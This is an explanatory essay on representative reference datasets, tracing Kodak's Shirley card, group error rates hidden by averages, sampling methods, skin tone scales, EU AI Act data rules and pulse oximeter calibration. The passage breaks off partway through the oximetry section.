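# Representative reference datasets: how calibration standards, test sets and training data affect underrepresented groups

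## The Shirley card and the three uses of a reference dataset

A reference dataset is a set of cases that people use to calibrate, test or train a system. The system may be a measuring instrument, such as a pulse oximeter, which clips onto a fingertip and estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, or a program that recognises faces or turns speech into text. The choice of which people or things go into the set affects how well the system works for everybody else. If the set leaves out people with dark skin, or speakers of a minority language, the system may make more mistakes with them. Its makers may not notice, because they look for mistakes in the same set.

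The three uses differ in whether and how they change the system. In calibration, an engineer adjusts an instrument until its output agrees with a calibration standard, a reference whose correct values are already known. In testing, the engineer leaves the system unchanged and counts its errors on a test set, a collection of cases kept out of training. In training, an algorithm adjusts a program's internal numbers until its answers fit a set of cases called the training data. In all three uses, it matters whether the cases represent the target population, which is the people or cases the system will be used on. A group is a part of that population that shares an attribute such as skin tone, sex, age, language or hospital.

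The best-known example of a reference that left groups out is the Shirley card, as photo laboratory workers called it. This was a picture of a white woman that Kodak supplied to laboratories from the 1950s for setting their printing machines. Kodak then sold almost all the colour film in the United States. *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020) traces a preference for white skin from the portrait photographers of the 1840s, through the card, to face recognition programs. *The Racial Bias Built Into Photography* (Lewis, 2019) makes the same connection. The comparison is useful, but looser than it first appears.

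### How a laboratory used the card

To make a colour print, a machine shines light through a negative onto light-sensitive paper. Coloured filters control how much red, green and blue light reaches the paper. Machines, papers and chemical baths vary a little, and each variation shifts the colours, so a laboratory needed a way to check whether its machine was printing colours correctly.

Before 1954 this was Kodak's own concern, since customers brought their used film back to the company for printing. That year the federal government moved to break up the monopoly, and Kodak agreed to stop including the cost of printing in the price of its film. Ray DeMoulin, who ran the company's photo technology division, recalled the consequences in NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014). Kodak needed a printer small enough for independent laboratories, and a kit with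 which they could set it. His account agrees in outline with the podcast 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards* and with Wessling, in *The “Shirley Card” Legacy*, an article for the National Gallery of Art. The procedure went like this:

1. Kodak photographed a model in its studio and made a print with the colours and densities that it wanted.
2. It sent the laboratory this reference print, together with a negative of the same picture.
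3. The laboratory made its own print from the negative.
4. A technician compared the two prints. If the laboratory's print looked too blue or too dark, the technician adjusted the printer and tried again.
5. Once the two matched, the technician ran customers' film through the machine.

In the podcast's version, the laboratory also developed the film that came with the card, so a mismatch could come from the chemicals or the printer. The technician had to work out which.

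The kit contained normal, overexposed and underexposed negatives of the same scene, with a print of each, according to *NPR story on Kodak Shirley negatives*, a post on a photographers' forum by Bob Shanebrook, who wrote a book on how Kodak made its film. Customers' negatives vary in the same way. In its 2017 data sheet, *KODAK PROFESSIONAL ENDURA Premier Paper*, Kodak Alaris still told laboratories to run "normal and slope" control negatives, slope being how strongly the printer changes its exposure when a negative is denser or thinner than usual. The kit therefore covered variation in exposure, but for decades it showed only one kind of skin.

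The U.S. Army training text *Standard Negative and Color Printing* recommends a face as a reference because small shifts of colour show up readily in it, whereas a sunset or a flower can look pleasing over a wide range of settings. But the text ranks a plain grey card above any face. For motion pictures, Kodak specified a grey patch that reflected 16 per cent of the light, with fixed density values that a laboratory could check by instrument. Density measures how much light the film blocks. The European Patent Office's *A color printing control system and method* describes a printer that automated the comparison. A probe read the density of the laboratory's print, and a microprocessor corrected the settings based on the difference between that density and a reference print's.

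Kodak's data sheet for its Portra films shows the problem with using a face as a standard. It lists the density that a correctly exposed negative should have at the subject's forehead. For two of the films, the range is 1.08 to 1.18 for a light complexion and 0.93 to 1.03 for a dark one. The ranges do not overlap, so a technician who aimed for the first range on every forehead would get dark skin wrong. Kodak therefore warns against relying on foreheads and recommends the grey card. But the card shows only whether neutral tones come out right, and a film can render grey well while failing to distinguish one brown from another.

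Resetting the printer for each customer would have largely avoided this problem, but most one-hour labs did not do so, according to 99% Invisible, because they sold speed and low prices. They calibrated the printer to the Shirley card and then printed hundreds of rolls a day. Wessling points out that this did not account for the light or the people in a particular scene.

### From white models to mixed cards

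Much of the card's published history comes from Lorna Roth, a communications scholar at Concordia University in Montreal. She first heard of the problem in 1995 from a man who had bought a Kodak laboratory and could not get dark skin to print properly at any setting. The machine's documentation did not mention that skin tones differ. Roth then interviewed staff at Kodak and at television networks in several countries, and she tells the story in Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016).

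She places the first model in the 1940s and thinks the woman was probably an office worker at Kodak or the wife of an employee. NPR identifies the model as Shirley Page, who posed in the studio for the company's new products, and dates the card to the mid-1950s. The later date deserves more trust because it relies on the memory of the man in charge and fits a public event, the break-up of 1954. Later models were also called Shirley. All the early ones were white, and many of the cards carried the word "normal".

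Roth takes the word "normal" as a message about skin, but it may have referred to exposure. Kodak's Portra sheet names its control negatives by exposure level: very under, under, normal, over and very over. The sheet is decades newer than the first cards, however, so it does not establish what the tag meant in the 1950s. According to msage, a laboratory worker writing in another forum discussion, *Kodak Film Calibration*, Kodak chose the model because she had "normal" Caucasian skin, and a later Shirley said that she had to avoid getting a suntan. The exposure reading still seems more likely. Roth's point does not depend entirely on the word's original meaning, because a technician who saw it beside a white face every morning could easily take it as a description of skin.

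Kodak received early complaints about how its film rendered dark skin. Roth reports that in the 1950s the company had a contract for school graduation photographs in Rochester, New York, its home city. When dark-skinned and light-skinned children were photographed together, the dark faces lost their features and the light ones came out overexposed. Children photographed one at a time looked much better, because the photographer could compensate. Ramirez (2020), in *How 20th Century Camera Film Captured a Snapshot of American Bias*, dates the complaints to the 1960s and connects them with the desegregation of schools after 1954. While schools were segregated, the two groups didn't appear in the same class photographs, so the flaw went unnoticed. Earl Kage, a former manager of Kodak's research studios, remembered the parents' complaints, but told Roth that as far as he knew nobody at the time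 treated the rendering of black skin as a serious problem.

According to Roth, pressure from professional clients led Kodak to widen the range of tones in its film. In the mid-1960s and 1970s, a chocolate company complained that its advertisements did not show the difference between dark, bittersweet and milk chocolate, and furniture makers complained that stains and wood grains looked wrong. Priceonomics names Kathy Connor, a Kodak executive, as a source for this. Kodak also wanted to enter the Japanese market, which Fuji dominated, and wedding photographers needed to show a white gown and a black tuxedo in one picture. A professional film for weddings came out in the early 1980s. Priceonomics dates a consumer film, Kodacolor VR-G, to 1986, and Gold Max followed in the 1990s. Richard Wien, who managed the research laboratory, said in 1997 that Gold Max could photograph "the details of a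 dark horse in low light". Roth suspects this was code for dark skin.

Former employees recall that Kodak did use dark-skinned models in its tests. Jim Lyon, who joined the company in the 1970s, told NPR that it recognised the problem with its all-white cards, and that he began to use Black models heavily in its tests. One former researcher, who replied to Brown in a forum thread called *Kodak's Shirley*, recalled test pictures with a freckled redhead, a brunette from central Europe and an African American woman, as well as Asian subjects. In a second thread, *White skin bias in old stock film*, he dated pictures with up to three skin types to the 1960s and 1970s, and wrote that they were meant to help find one printer setting that would suit everybody. He posted an example with the faces hidden, but another member could not tell the three skin tones apart, so the picture is weak evidence.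 If he and Lyon remember correctly, Kodak used dark-skinned models in its tests for years before a better film went on sale, so including them was evidently not enough to force a change.

The cards changed last. Roth dates two reference cards showing African, Asian and Caucasian women to 1996 and 1997, and remarks that all three women are rather pale. Lewis reproduces a multiracial card dated 1995. Laboratories were slow to adopt the new cards, probably because they were used to the old ones, and digital photography soon made the procedure unnecessary.

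The evidence for this history is uneven. Surviving cards and data sheets show what the standards looked like and how laboratories used them. An advertisement by Kodak (1987) pairs the VR-G film with a celebration of Black history, so the company was advertising to Black customers by then. The story that chocolate and furniture led Kodak to change its film rests on what executives told Roth long after the events. Lewis, Ramirez, Priceonomics and 99% Invisible all draw on her research, so their agreement adds little support. The account of Lyon's tests likewise rests on his own recollection.

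### Which part was the test and which the training

The Shirley card was a calibration standard, but technicians also used it as a test set when they inferred from it that other pictures would print well. "If Shirley looked good, everything else was OK," Jersson Garcia, a technician at a Hollywood laboratory, told NPR. That inference is sound only for pictures that resemble the card. A printer could reproduce Shirley perfectly and still lose the detail in a dark face, and checking Shirley's print would not reveal the problem. As a test set, the card had only one subject, and she was not from the group that the process served worst.

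Much of the fault lay in the film, which Kodak's chemists had designed before any laboratory opened a kit. Film has a dynamic range, the span between the darkest and lightest tones it can record at once. If the range is narrow, a photographer who exposes for a light face loses detail in a dark one, and exposing for the dark face loses detail in the light one. Roth told 99% Invisible that the film also rendered different browns as nearly the same brown. Adjusting the printer could not restore detail missing from the negative. Ramirez reports that in 2015 the photographers Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin tested the old film and found that it could not record the necessary range of exposure.

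The closest equivalent to training data in this history is the set of pictures Kodak used to judge its experimental films. A 1967 advertisement in the trade magazine Business Screen describes how this worked. Kage shot a scene on a trial film, usually with a plot no more complicated than "pretty girl reclines on sofa and smiles on signal". Depending on the results, Kodak might make the film faster or slower, change the process, or alter the dyes and couplers (the chemicals that form the dyes). Kage then shot the scene again. The advertisement presents Kodak's work as the company wanted customers to see it, and it does not mention the model's skin, but it is contemporary evidence that Kodak used test pictures to adjust the chemistry of its films.

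Shanebrook describes an even closer parallel in the films that Kodak introduced after 2000. Designers simulated a film on a computer and changed its characteristics in small steps until the picture looked the way they wanted. They then calculated what the real film would need to match the simulation. Training a model is similar, except that it uses a formula for error instead of the designers' visual judgment.

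The Shirley card therefore could not reveal the fault in the film, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. Indeed, film improved in the 1980s while many laboratories still matched their prints to a white woman, and the mixed cards arrived about ten years later. Had those cards arrived in 1960, technicians would have seen the problem, but with one setting for every face they could only have shifted it from some customers to others. Television engineers ran into the same limit. Roth recounts that Whoopi Goldberg, who has dark skin, and the pale Barbara Walters needed such different settings that for a while each had to have her own camera. Engineers at Philips responded with a prototype camera that stored two skin-tone settings.

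Some photographers reject the idea that film was at fault. In *White skin bias in old stock film*, a cinematographer with decades of experience blames careless exposure, development and printing. Another participant suspects the photographic paper, which holds a narrower range of tones than the negative. According to 99% Invisible, school photographers also contributed by measuring the light once and keeping the same setting all day. A bad print is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so someone would have to examine the negative. If the dark face has detail there, the printer or the paper lost it. If it has none, the problem began with the film or the exposure.

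The analogy with machine learning is weakest for training. A card is one image, which a person matches by eye with a few controls, while a model may learn from millions of cases and adjust a vast number of internal values. A printer with one setting must treat a dark face exactly as it treats Shirley's, but a model can respond differently to different faces, so better results for one group need not always mean worse results for another. What a model learns from one group may also help with another. A program that has learned to find eyes and mouths mostly in light faces, for example, has probably learned something that helps with dark ones. Film offers a faint parallel, since a change that Kodak made for chocolate and walnut also improved faces. A group's absence from the training data therefore does not determine how badly the model will perform for that group, and adding the group may help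 a great deal, a little or not at all.

The remedies also differ. Adding new cases to the training data changes the model itself. Adding them to a test set only lets the model's makers see how it performs on those cases, just as adding a card showing several skin tones to the kit left the film's chemistry unchanged.

The comparison holds well for how long a standard lasts once people adopt it. 99% Invisible pairs the Shirley card with a picture of Lena Forsen, a Swedish model, which researchers at the University of Southern California cropped from a 1972 *Playboy* centrefold to test methods of compressing images. Digitised pictures were scarce then, and reusing the same one let researchers compare new algorithms directly with older ones. It became one of the most common images in the field. Garcia's laboratory was still using a Shirley from the 1980s in 2014 to set its machines back to neutral.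 Because a test set has to stay the same for results to be comparable from year to year, its gaps persist.

### How an average hides a gap

The Army's training text advises that a standard negative should be "typical of the majority of negatives to be printed", which is sensible for a laboratory that wants most of its prints to come out right. Roth guesses that Kodak saw no need to look further because most people who bought cameras in the 1950s were white. Kodak had less excuse later. Everard Williams Jr., who worked in a one-hour laboratory in the 1980s, told 99% Invisible that the customers were "everybody". With such a mix of customers, a standard that suits the majority can still produce a good average, because the majority accounts for most of the prints.

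Suppose that every member of the target population belongs to exactly one group. Write *p* for a group's share of the population and *e* for its error rate, the fraction of its cases that the system gets wrong. The average error *E* is the sum over the groups of share times error:

*E* = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*e*ₖ

A system that errs on 2% of cases for 95% of people and on 12% of cases for the other 5% has an average error rate of 2.5% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12%). The smaller group's error rate is six times the larger group's, yet the average is only half a percentage point above the larger group's rate. If the test set left out the smaller group, the measured error rate would be 2%, and few engineers would find the difference between 2% and 2.5% alarming.

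The same weights distort the choice of what to improve. Each row below changes the system in a different way.

| Change to the system | Error for the 95% | Error for the 5% | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Smaller group's error halved | 2% | 6% | 2.2% |
| Larger group's error cut by a quarter | 1.5% | 12% | about 2.0% |
| Larger group gains, smaller group loses | 1% | 20% | 1.95% |

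An engineer who watches only the average will prefer a half-point cut for the majority to a six-point cut for the minority. The last row is worse, because the system has the best score in the table even though it has become much less reliable for one person in twenty.

The average error *E* limits a group's error rate, but only loosely. Since no term in the sum can be negative, a group's error rate cannot exceed *E* divided by its share *p* of the population. With an average of 2.5%, a group that makes up 5% of the population could have an error rate as high as 50%. For a group that makes up 1%, the average sets no limit. The system could fail every member of that group and err on about 1.5% of everyone else's cases, and the average would still be 2.5%.

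An average over a test set uses the group shares in that set for the formula, and these may differ from the shares in the target population. On a test set with equal numbers from the two groups, the same system in the first row would score 7% instead of 2.5%. To see how it treats the smaller group, a reader needs that group's own error rate of 12%, which is available only if somebody has recorded which cases belong to the group and counted their errors separately.

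## Deciding whom the data should represent

Before anyone can report errors separately for each group, someone has to decide which groups to record and how many cases to collect from each. Both decisions depend on the target population. A hospital that wants a program to read photographs of its own patients' skin needs different data from a company that plans to sell the program worldwide. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) recommend that the makers of a dataset write down its purpose and target population, how they chose the cases, and their evidence that the result is good enough for that purpose. They advise against simply calling a dataset "representative", because the word has several meanings and a dataset can satisfy one but not another.

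### What "representative" can mean

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted out the uses of the word in four papers published in 1979 and 1980. As Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard summarise them, there are six:

- praise for the data, with no reasons given
- the absence of selective forces, so that nothing favoured some cases over others
- a miniature, in which each group has the same share as in the population
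- a typical or ideal case that stands for the rest
- coverage, meaning that the sample includes every relevant part of the population, in whatever proportions
- a deliberately vague term, which the writer then makes precise by describing how the sample was drawn

Including equal numbers from each group is a strict form of coverage. A looser form sets a minimum for each group and lets larger groups exceed it.

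Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked for these meanings in 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two machine-learning conferences in 2021. Coverage was the most common substantive claim, appearing in 61% of the papers at the first conference and 84% at the second. The miniature meaning appeared in 14% and 31%, respectively. Nearly one paper in ten at the first conference called its data representative without justification.

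Of these meanings of "representative", the typical case is the riskiest for small groups. The Shirley card was one such reference, and *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes another. In the 1920s Robert and Helen Lynd studied Muncie, Indiana, as a town "as representative as possible" of American life. They chose it partly because it had few Black and foreign-born residents, though they admitted this was unusual for an industrial city. They also left its Black residents out of their results. Many readers still took their book, *Middletown*, as a portrait of the whole country.

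Miniatures and coverage samples also give different results, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard showed with US census data. They trained simple models to predict the incomes of working people in California. They trained one on a miniature, a fifth of the available training records drawn in proportion from 54 combinations of age, sex and race. They trained the other on a coverage sample of the same size, chosen so that people with unusual characteristics were more likely to be included. On other Californians, the miniature model did almost exactly as well as a model trained on the full data, while the coverage model's squared error was about 5% higher. When they applied both models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better in 41 of the 50. So a miniature suits a system that will be used where its data came from, while a coverage sample offers some protection against distribution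 shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on.

The coverage sample also narrowed the gap between the model's treatment of white people and of Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the Californian records. But the measures of that gap compare patterns of predictions, so they don't show whether predictions for Native Americans became more accurate. The method also favours unusual records from any group, so it helps a small group only if that group's records look different from everyone else's.

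### From a representative sample to a representative method

Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, hoped for a sample that would be a miniature of the population and serve any purpose. Chasalow and Levy call this ideal universal representativeness, meaning that the sample matches the population's proportions on every variable at once.

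No sample short of the whole population can be a perfect miniature of it. The variables that might matter are endless, and nobody can check a match on a variable that wasn't recorded. Combinations of variables have to match too. A sample can, for example, have the right share of women and the right share of pensioners but hardly any women who are pensioners. A perfect miniature would even have to contain a smaller perfect miniature of itself, and so on, until too few cases remained to represent anything. Chasalow and Levy illustrate the problem with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, "The Congress", in which a group tries to assemble a body representing all people everywhere. Its members cannot settle whether one engineer could represent all engineers, including those of New Zealand.

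In the 1920s, the Italian government was about to destroy the original sheets of the 1921 census, and the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose a sample to keep for purposes that nobody could yet foresee. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven variables matched the national ones. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, reports that when they compared the sample with the whole country, the averages of other variables often agreed poorly. The distributions agreed even less well, including those of the seven matched variables.

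Gini and Galvani doubted that the phrase "a generally representative sample" could have any precise meaning. Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, replied by applying the word to the sampling method instead of the sample. He called a method representative if it lets the statistician calculate a range from any possible sample, and these ranges contain the true value with a frequency fixed in advance (99 times in 100, say), whatever the population is like. A particular sample may still mislead, but the statistician knows how often that will happen in the long run. Choosing districts by hand gives no such guarantee, because its accuracy depends on assumptions about how the variables are related, which only an extensive inquiry could test. Neyman compared relying on a few large districts to staking £100 on a single bet.

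He recommended stratified random sampling, in which the statistician divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. For a survey of Polish workers, he divided the country into 113 strata and drew 1,621 of 123,383 small census districts, averaging about 250 people each. He could then calculate a limit on the error before anyone had published the full census figures.

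Earlier work had assumed that the sample from each stratum should be proportional to the stratum's size, but Neyman saw no need for this. Someone building a dataset can take ten times as many cases from a small group as its share would suggest, then count each of them one-tenth as much when estimating an average for the whole population. The method is still representative in Neyman's sense, even though the dataset does not have the same proportions as the population.

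Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, objects that a sound method can still produce an unbalanced sample, and that survey researchers know this because they correct for it afterwards. The US National Comorbidity Survey's largely random sample was 47.5% male, compared with 49.1% of the population, so researchers gave the men more weight. But researchers disagree on what to correct. The American survey adjusted for seven variables, a similar German one for four, and an Australian one for none. Zhao would call a sample representative if it is balanced on all the relevant features, however it was drawn.

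Neyman's case is stronger where random sampling is possible, because random sampling also covers variables that nobody thought to check. But much machine-learning data is not randomly sampled. Nobody knows what chance a given face had of ending up in a set of photographs collected from the web, so the right weights can't be calculated from the sampling design. The builders of such a dataset have to use Zhao's approach and compare its composition with that of the target population. They then face the same problem as Gini and Galvani, because a dataset that matches the population on age and sex may still be unrepresentative in lighting, cameras or disease.

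### Dividing 10,000 cases among three groups

Suppose that a target population consists of three groups, with shares of 85%, 12% and 3%, and that the budget allows 10,000 cases. The allocation, meaning the way a dataset of fixed size is divided among groups, could follow any of three rules:

1. In proportion: each group gets its share of the population.
2. Equally: each group gets a third of the cases.
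3. With a minimum: no group gets fewer than 1,000. The smallest group therefore gets 1,000, and the other two divide the remaining 9,000 in the ratio 85 to 12.

The last two columns of the table show the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, when the 10,000 cases are used to test a system that errs on 10% of cases in every group. The overall figure weights each group by its share of the population.

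| Allocation | 85% group | 12% group | 3% group | Margin, everyone | Margin, smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 8,500 | 1,200 | 300 | ±0.59 | ±3.4 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,334 | ±0.87 | ±1.0 |
| Minimum of 1,000 | 7,887 | 1,113 | 1,000 | ±0.60 | ±1.9 |

The proportional division suits estimates of how often the system will fail overall, or how common something is in the population. It needs no weights, but the smallest group's measured error rate could easily be 7% or 13% when the true rate is 10%. The equal division is best for comparing groups, because each group's error rate is about equally precise. Its plain average treats all groups as the same size, so it must be reweighted to give an overall figure for the real population.

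The minimum is a compromise that nearly halves the margin for the smallest group and adds only a hundredth of a point to the margin for everyone. It suits a general-purpose test set that has to be used to answer both questions. The representation ratio is a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the population. The minimum raises this ratio from 1 to 3.3 for the smallest group and lowers it only to 0.93 for the other two. Equal division would raise the smallest group's ratio to 11.

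The cost of screening may decide the matter. If the builders cannot tell in advance who belongs to the smallest group, they will have to screen about 33,000 people to find 1,000 members, and about 111,000 to find 3,334. For training data, the best division also depends on how much a system learns from each extra case, which these margins do not measure. Neyman's work also gives a formula for the allocation that makes an overall estimate most precise, which comes up again with the training mix.

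### Choosing groups by skin tone

All these calculations assume that the groups are known. According to Chasalow and Levy, a variable may be chosen because it is related to what the system measures or because it matters socially or politically. Both reasons often apply to skin tone, which affects how a camera or light sensor works and is also a basis for discrimination. Skin tone is commonly recorded in three ways, which measure different things.

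**The Fitzpatrick scale** sorts people into six types by how readily their skin burns or tans. Dermatologists developed it to set doses of ultraviolet light. According to *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, it began with four types for fairer skin, and two types for darker skin came later. The scale is a questionnaire about how skin reacts to sunlight, but researchers often use it to classify skin colour, guessing the type from a photograph. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* reports only a weak association between Fitzpatrick type and a visual colour scale.

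The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the Monk Skin Tone scale with Google to cover a wider range of people. The scale has ten shades, from light to dark, and a rater picks the closest match, so it records how skin looks to the rater.

**The individual typology angle (ITA)** is a number calculated from a colour measurement, usually by a device held against the skin:

ITA = (180° / π) × arctan((L∗ − 50) / b∗)

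Here L∗ is lightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, and b∗ is how yellow the colour is. Skin with an L∗ of 65 and a b∗ of 15 has an angle of 45°. If L∗ falls to 35 and b∗ stays the same, the angle is −45°, so a lower angle means darker skin. The formula leaves out redness. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* that the classes into which researchers usually divide the angle came from more than 35,000 measurements, all of people of European ancestry.

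Weir and colleagues compared all three on 64 patients at a cancer centre in New York. Two raters who looked at the same skin in person agreed well on the Monk scale, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Repeated colorimeter measurements of ITA agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98 on a similar scale. The Fitzpatrick types came from a questionnaire and had no comparable figure, but people of the same type varied widely in measured skin colour. Differences between light and dark skin in an algorithm's melanoma scores for harmless spots were also clearer when the team sorted the scores by Monk shade than by Fitzpatrick type.

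Agreement on the Monk scale is lower in other settings. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), two annotators labelling photographs of faces chose the same shade only 38.8% of the time, though they came within one shade of each other 88% of the time. *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* found almost the same agreement among three annotators on both scales, 0.66 for Fitzpatrick and 0.64 for Monk, with very wide margins of error. The case for the Monk scale therefore depends more on its recording the right thing, skin colour, than on people applying it more consistently.

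Raters also affect the label. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), people rated their own skin, and those who identified as White chose lighter ratings than those who identified as Black, even when a device measured the same lightness. The shift was equivalent to 8.6 units of lightness (L∗) on the Monk scale and 4.7 on the Fitzpatrick scale. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that the order of the tones on the screen can change how uncertain annotators feel. There is no obvious correct answer to check the ratings against. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) used Monk's own labels as the truth, but for only 19 people.

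Measuring skin tone with a device avoids relying on a human rater, but devices can also disagree. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial instruments. Each instrument gave nearly the same reading twice, but one put the ITA about 36° lower than the other on average. That instrument gave one participant, who reported the fairest Fitzpatrick type, a reading that corresponds to the darkest. A fixed cut-off, such as the −50° that the US Food and Drug Administration proposes for pulse oximeter studies, would therefore select different people depending on the device. Calculating the ITA from a picture is even riskier. Weir and colleagues calculated it from magnified skin images, and the results barely agreed with the colorimeter readings (0.00 to 0.19).

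Builders of a sensor that shines light through the skin should therefore measure ITA directly and report which instrument they used. For existing photographs, it is reasonable to have several raters use the Monk scale. Wide bands of shades are safer than single shades because most disagreements between raters are over neighbouring shades. The Fitzpatrick type is worth recording when the question is about sunburn.

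### Racial labels in face datasets

Racial categories are harder to define than skin shades, and datasets rarely explain theirs. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined 92 image databases used for facial analysis and found no consistent set of racial categories. One database had only two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Fifteen labelled each image by race, and only six of those gave any explanation of how they had assigned the labels.

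Even datasets that use the same category names differ in whom they put in each category. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, took four face datasets that share the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a separate program on each dataset to predict its racial labels, then had all four programs label the same faces. A program that matched 90% of the labels in its own dataset matched only 72%, on average, in the other three.

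Agreement also varied by category, from a kappa of 0.615 for White faces to 0.78 for Black faces. High agreement may mean that the datasets all contain the same narrow range of people. Khan and Fu tested this with small sets of photographs from eight ethnic groups. The programs agreed much more on Gambian faces (0.89) than on Ethiopian ones (0.58), and much more on Icelandic faces (0.94) than on Sardinian ones (0.49).

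The programs might have disagreed only because they were trained on different faces. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a program on each part. For three of the four datasets, programs trained on parts of the same dataset agreed with one another more than the original four did, although each was trained on only a third as many faces. This suggests that the labelling rules differed, but it isn't conclusive, because pictures within one dataset also share cameras, sources and styles, and the ethnic sets held fewer than 50 faces each. Still, a low error rate for "White" or "South Asian" faces on one dataset is weak evidence about people with the same label in another. Builders should ask people how they identify where possible, and record whether each label came from the person or from an onlooker.

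### Combinations of attributes

A dataset can be balanced on every individual attribute and still leave out people with certain combinations of attributes. For example, a set of faces could be half women and half men, and half light-skinned and half dark-skinned, but contain no dark-skinned women because all the women are light-skinned and all the men are dark-skinned. Detecting such gaps requires counting the people in each combination.

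Covering every combination is difficult because the number of combinations is the product of the numbers of categories. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's 54 strata come from two sexes, three age bands and nine racial categories. Adding five hospitals and ten types of camera would make 2,700. A dataset of 10,000 cases would then have fewer than four per combination on average, and many combinations would have none, because people are not spread evenly. Guaranteeing 1,000 cases for each would take 2.7 million. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, whose developers found they could balance only one attribute at a time before the subgroups became too small.

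Builders therefore have to choose which combinations get their own minimum. A combination should have one if there is a physical reason to expect problems, if earlier systems have failed on it, or if mistakes would be especially harmful to the people in it. For the rest, a computer can search for combinations that fall below a threshold, and the builders can decide which gaps matter.

### What the EU AI Act requires

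In the European Union, some of these choices are becoming legal duties. Article 10 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. (Validation data are cases that developers use to tune a system during training.) High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI safety components in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. If a system involves no training, the requirements apply only to its testing data.

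The Act ties the standard of "sufficiently representative" to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. It does not specify how to measure representativeness, and it prescribes neither proportional nor equal numbers. Several datasets may meet the standard together even if none does so alone. Providers must also state what the data are supposed to measure and represent, examine them for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. Documenting the target population, the groups and the reasons for the allocation would help a provider show that the data meet the standard, since a bare claim that they are representative would be hard to defend.

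Checking for bias often requires information that European data protection law treats as sensitive, such as ethnic origin or health. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as first adopted, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, not share the data with other parties, delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why they needed the data. Age and sex are not among the sensitive categories, so recording them falls under the ordinary data protection rules.

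In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this permission into a new Article 4a and extending it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The proposal was part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators disagreed about how strict the test of necessity should be, so anyone relying on the wider permission should check the conditions in the current consolidated text.

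The same 2026 package postponed the duties in Article 10. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

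## Calibrating an instrument: pulse oximeters and lung function tests

A pulse oximeter depends on a reference dataset, much as a photo printer did. Its maker takes readings from a small group of volunteers, measures the oxygen in their blood directly, fits a curve to the results and builds that curve into every device it sells. Many of these devices read too high on people with dark skin, and calibration on too few dark-skinned volunteers explains only part of the error. For lung function tests, by contrast, laboratories used a separate curve for each racial group for decades and have recently begun to replace these with a single curve.

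### How an oximeter turns light into a percentage

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of it that has oxygen bound to it. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs far more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, but the two differ much less in how they absorb near-infrared light. An oximeter therefore shines both kinds of light through a fingertip, usually at wavelengths of about 660 and 940 nanometres, and compares how much of each comes out.

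Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb most of the light, but they absorb a steady amount. Each heartbeat pushes a little more arterial blood into the finger, which briefly dims the light. For each colour, the device divides this beat-to-beat change, Δ*T*, by the average amount of light coming through, *T*. It then divides the red result by the infrared one to get the "ratio of ratios", *R*:

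*R* = (Δ*T* / *T* for red light) ÷ (Δ*T* / *T* for infrared light)

Dividing by *T* should, in principle, cancel the effect of anything that does not pulse, including skin pigment. If pigment blocked half of all the red light, Δ*T* and *T* would both halve and *R* would stay the same.

Tissue scatters light in complicated ways, so makers find the link between *R* and saturation by experiment. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of study. A volunteer with a catheter in a wrist artery breathes air with increasing amounts of nitrogen, so the oxygen in the blood falls in steps. At each step, the researchers record the oximeter's output, draw arterial blood and measure its true saturation with a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter. The maker then fits a straight line or gentle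 curve to these pairs of measurements. If the fit is a straight line, the reading, which doctors call SpO₂, is a constant minus a multiple of *R*.

A common textbook approximation, useful only as an illustration, is SpO₂ = 110 − 25*R*. A ratio *R* of 0.8 gives a reading of 90%. Suppose that pigment lowers the ratio to 0.7 while the true saturation stays at 90%. The device then reads 92.5%, and a doctor who gives extra oxygen below 92% would not give it.

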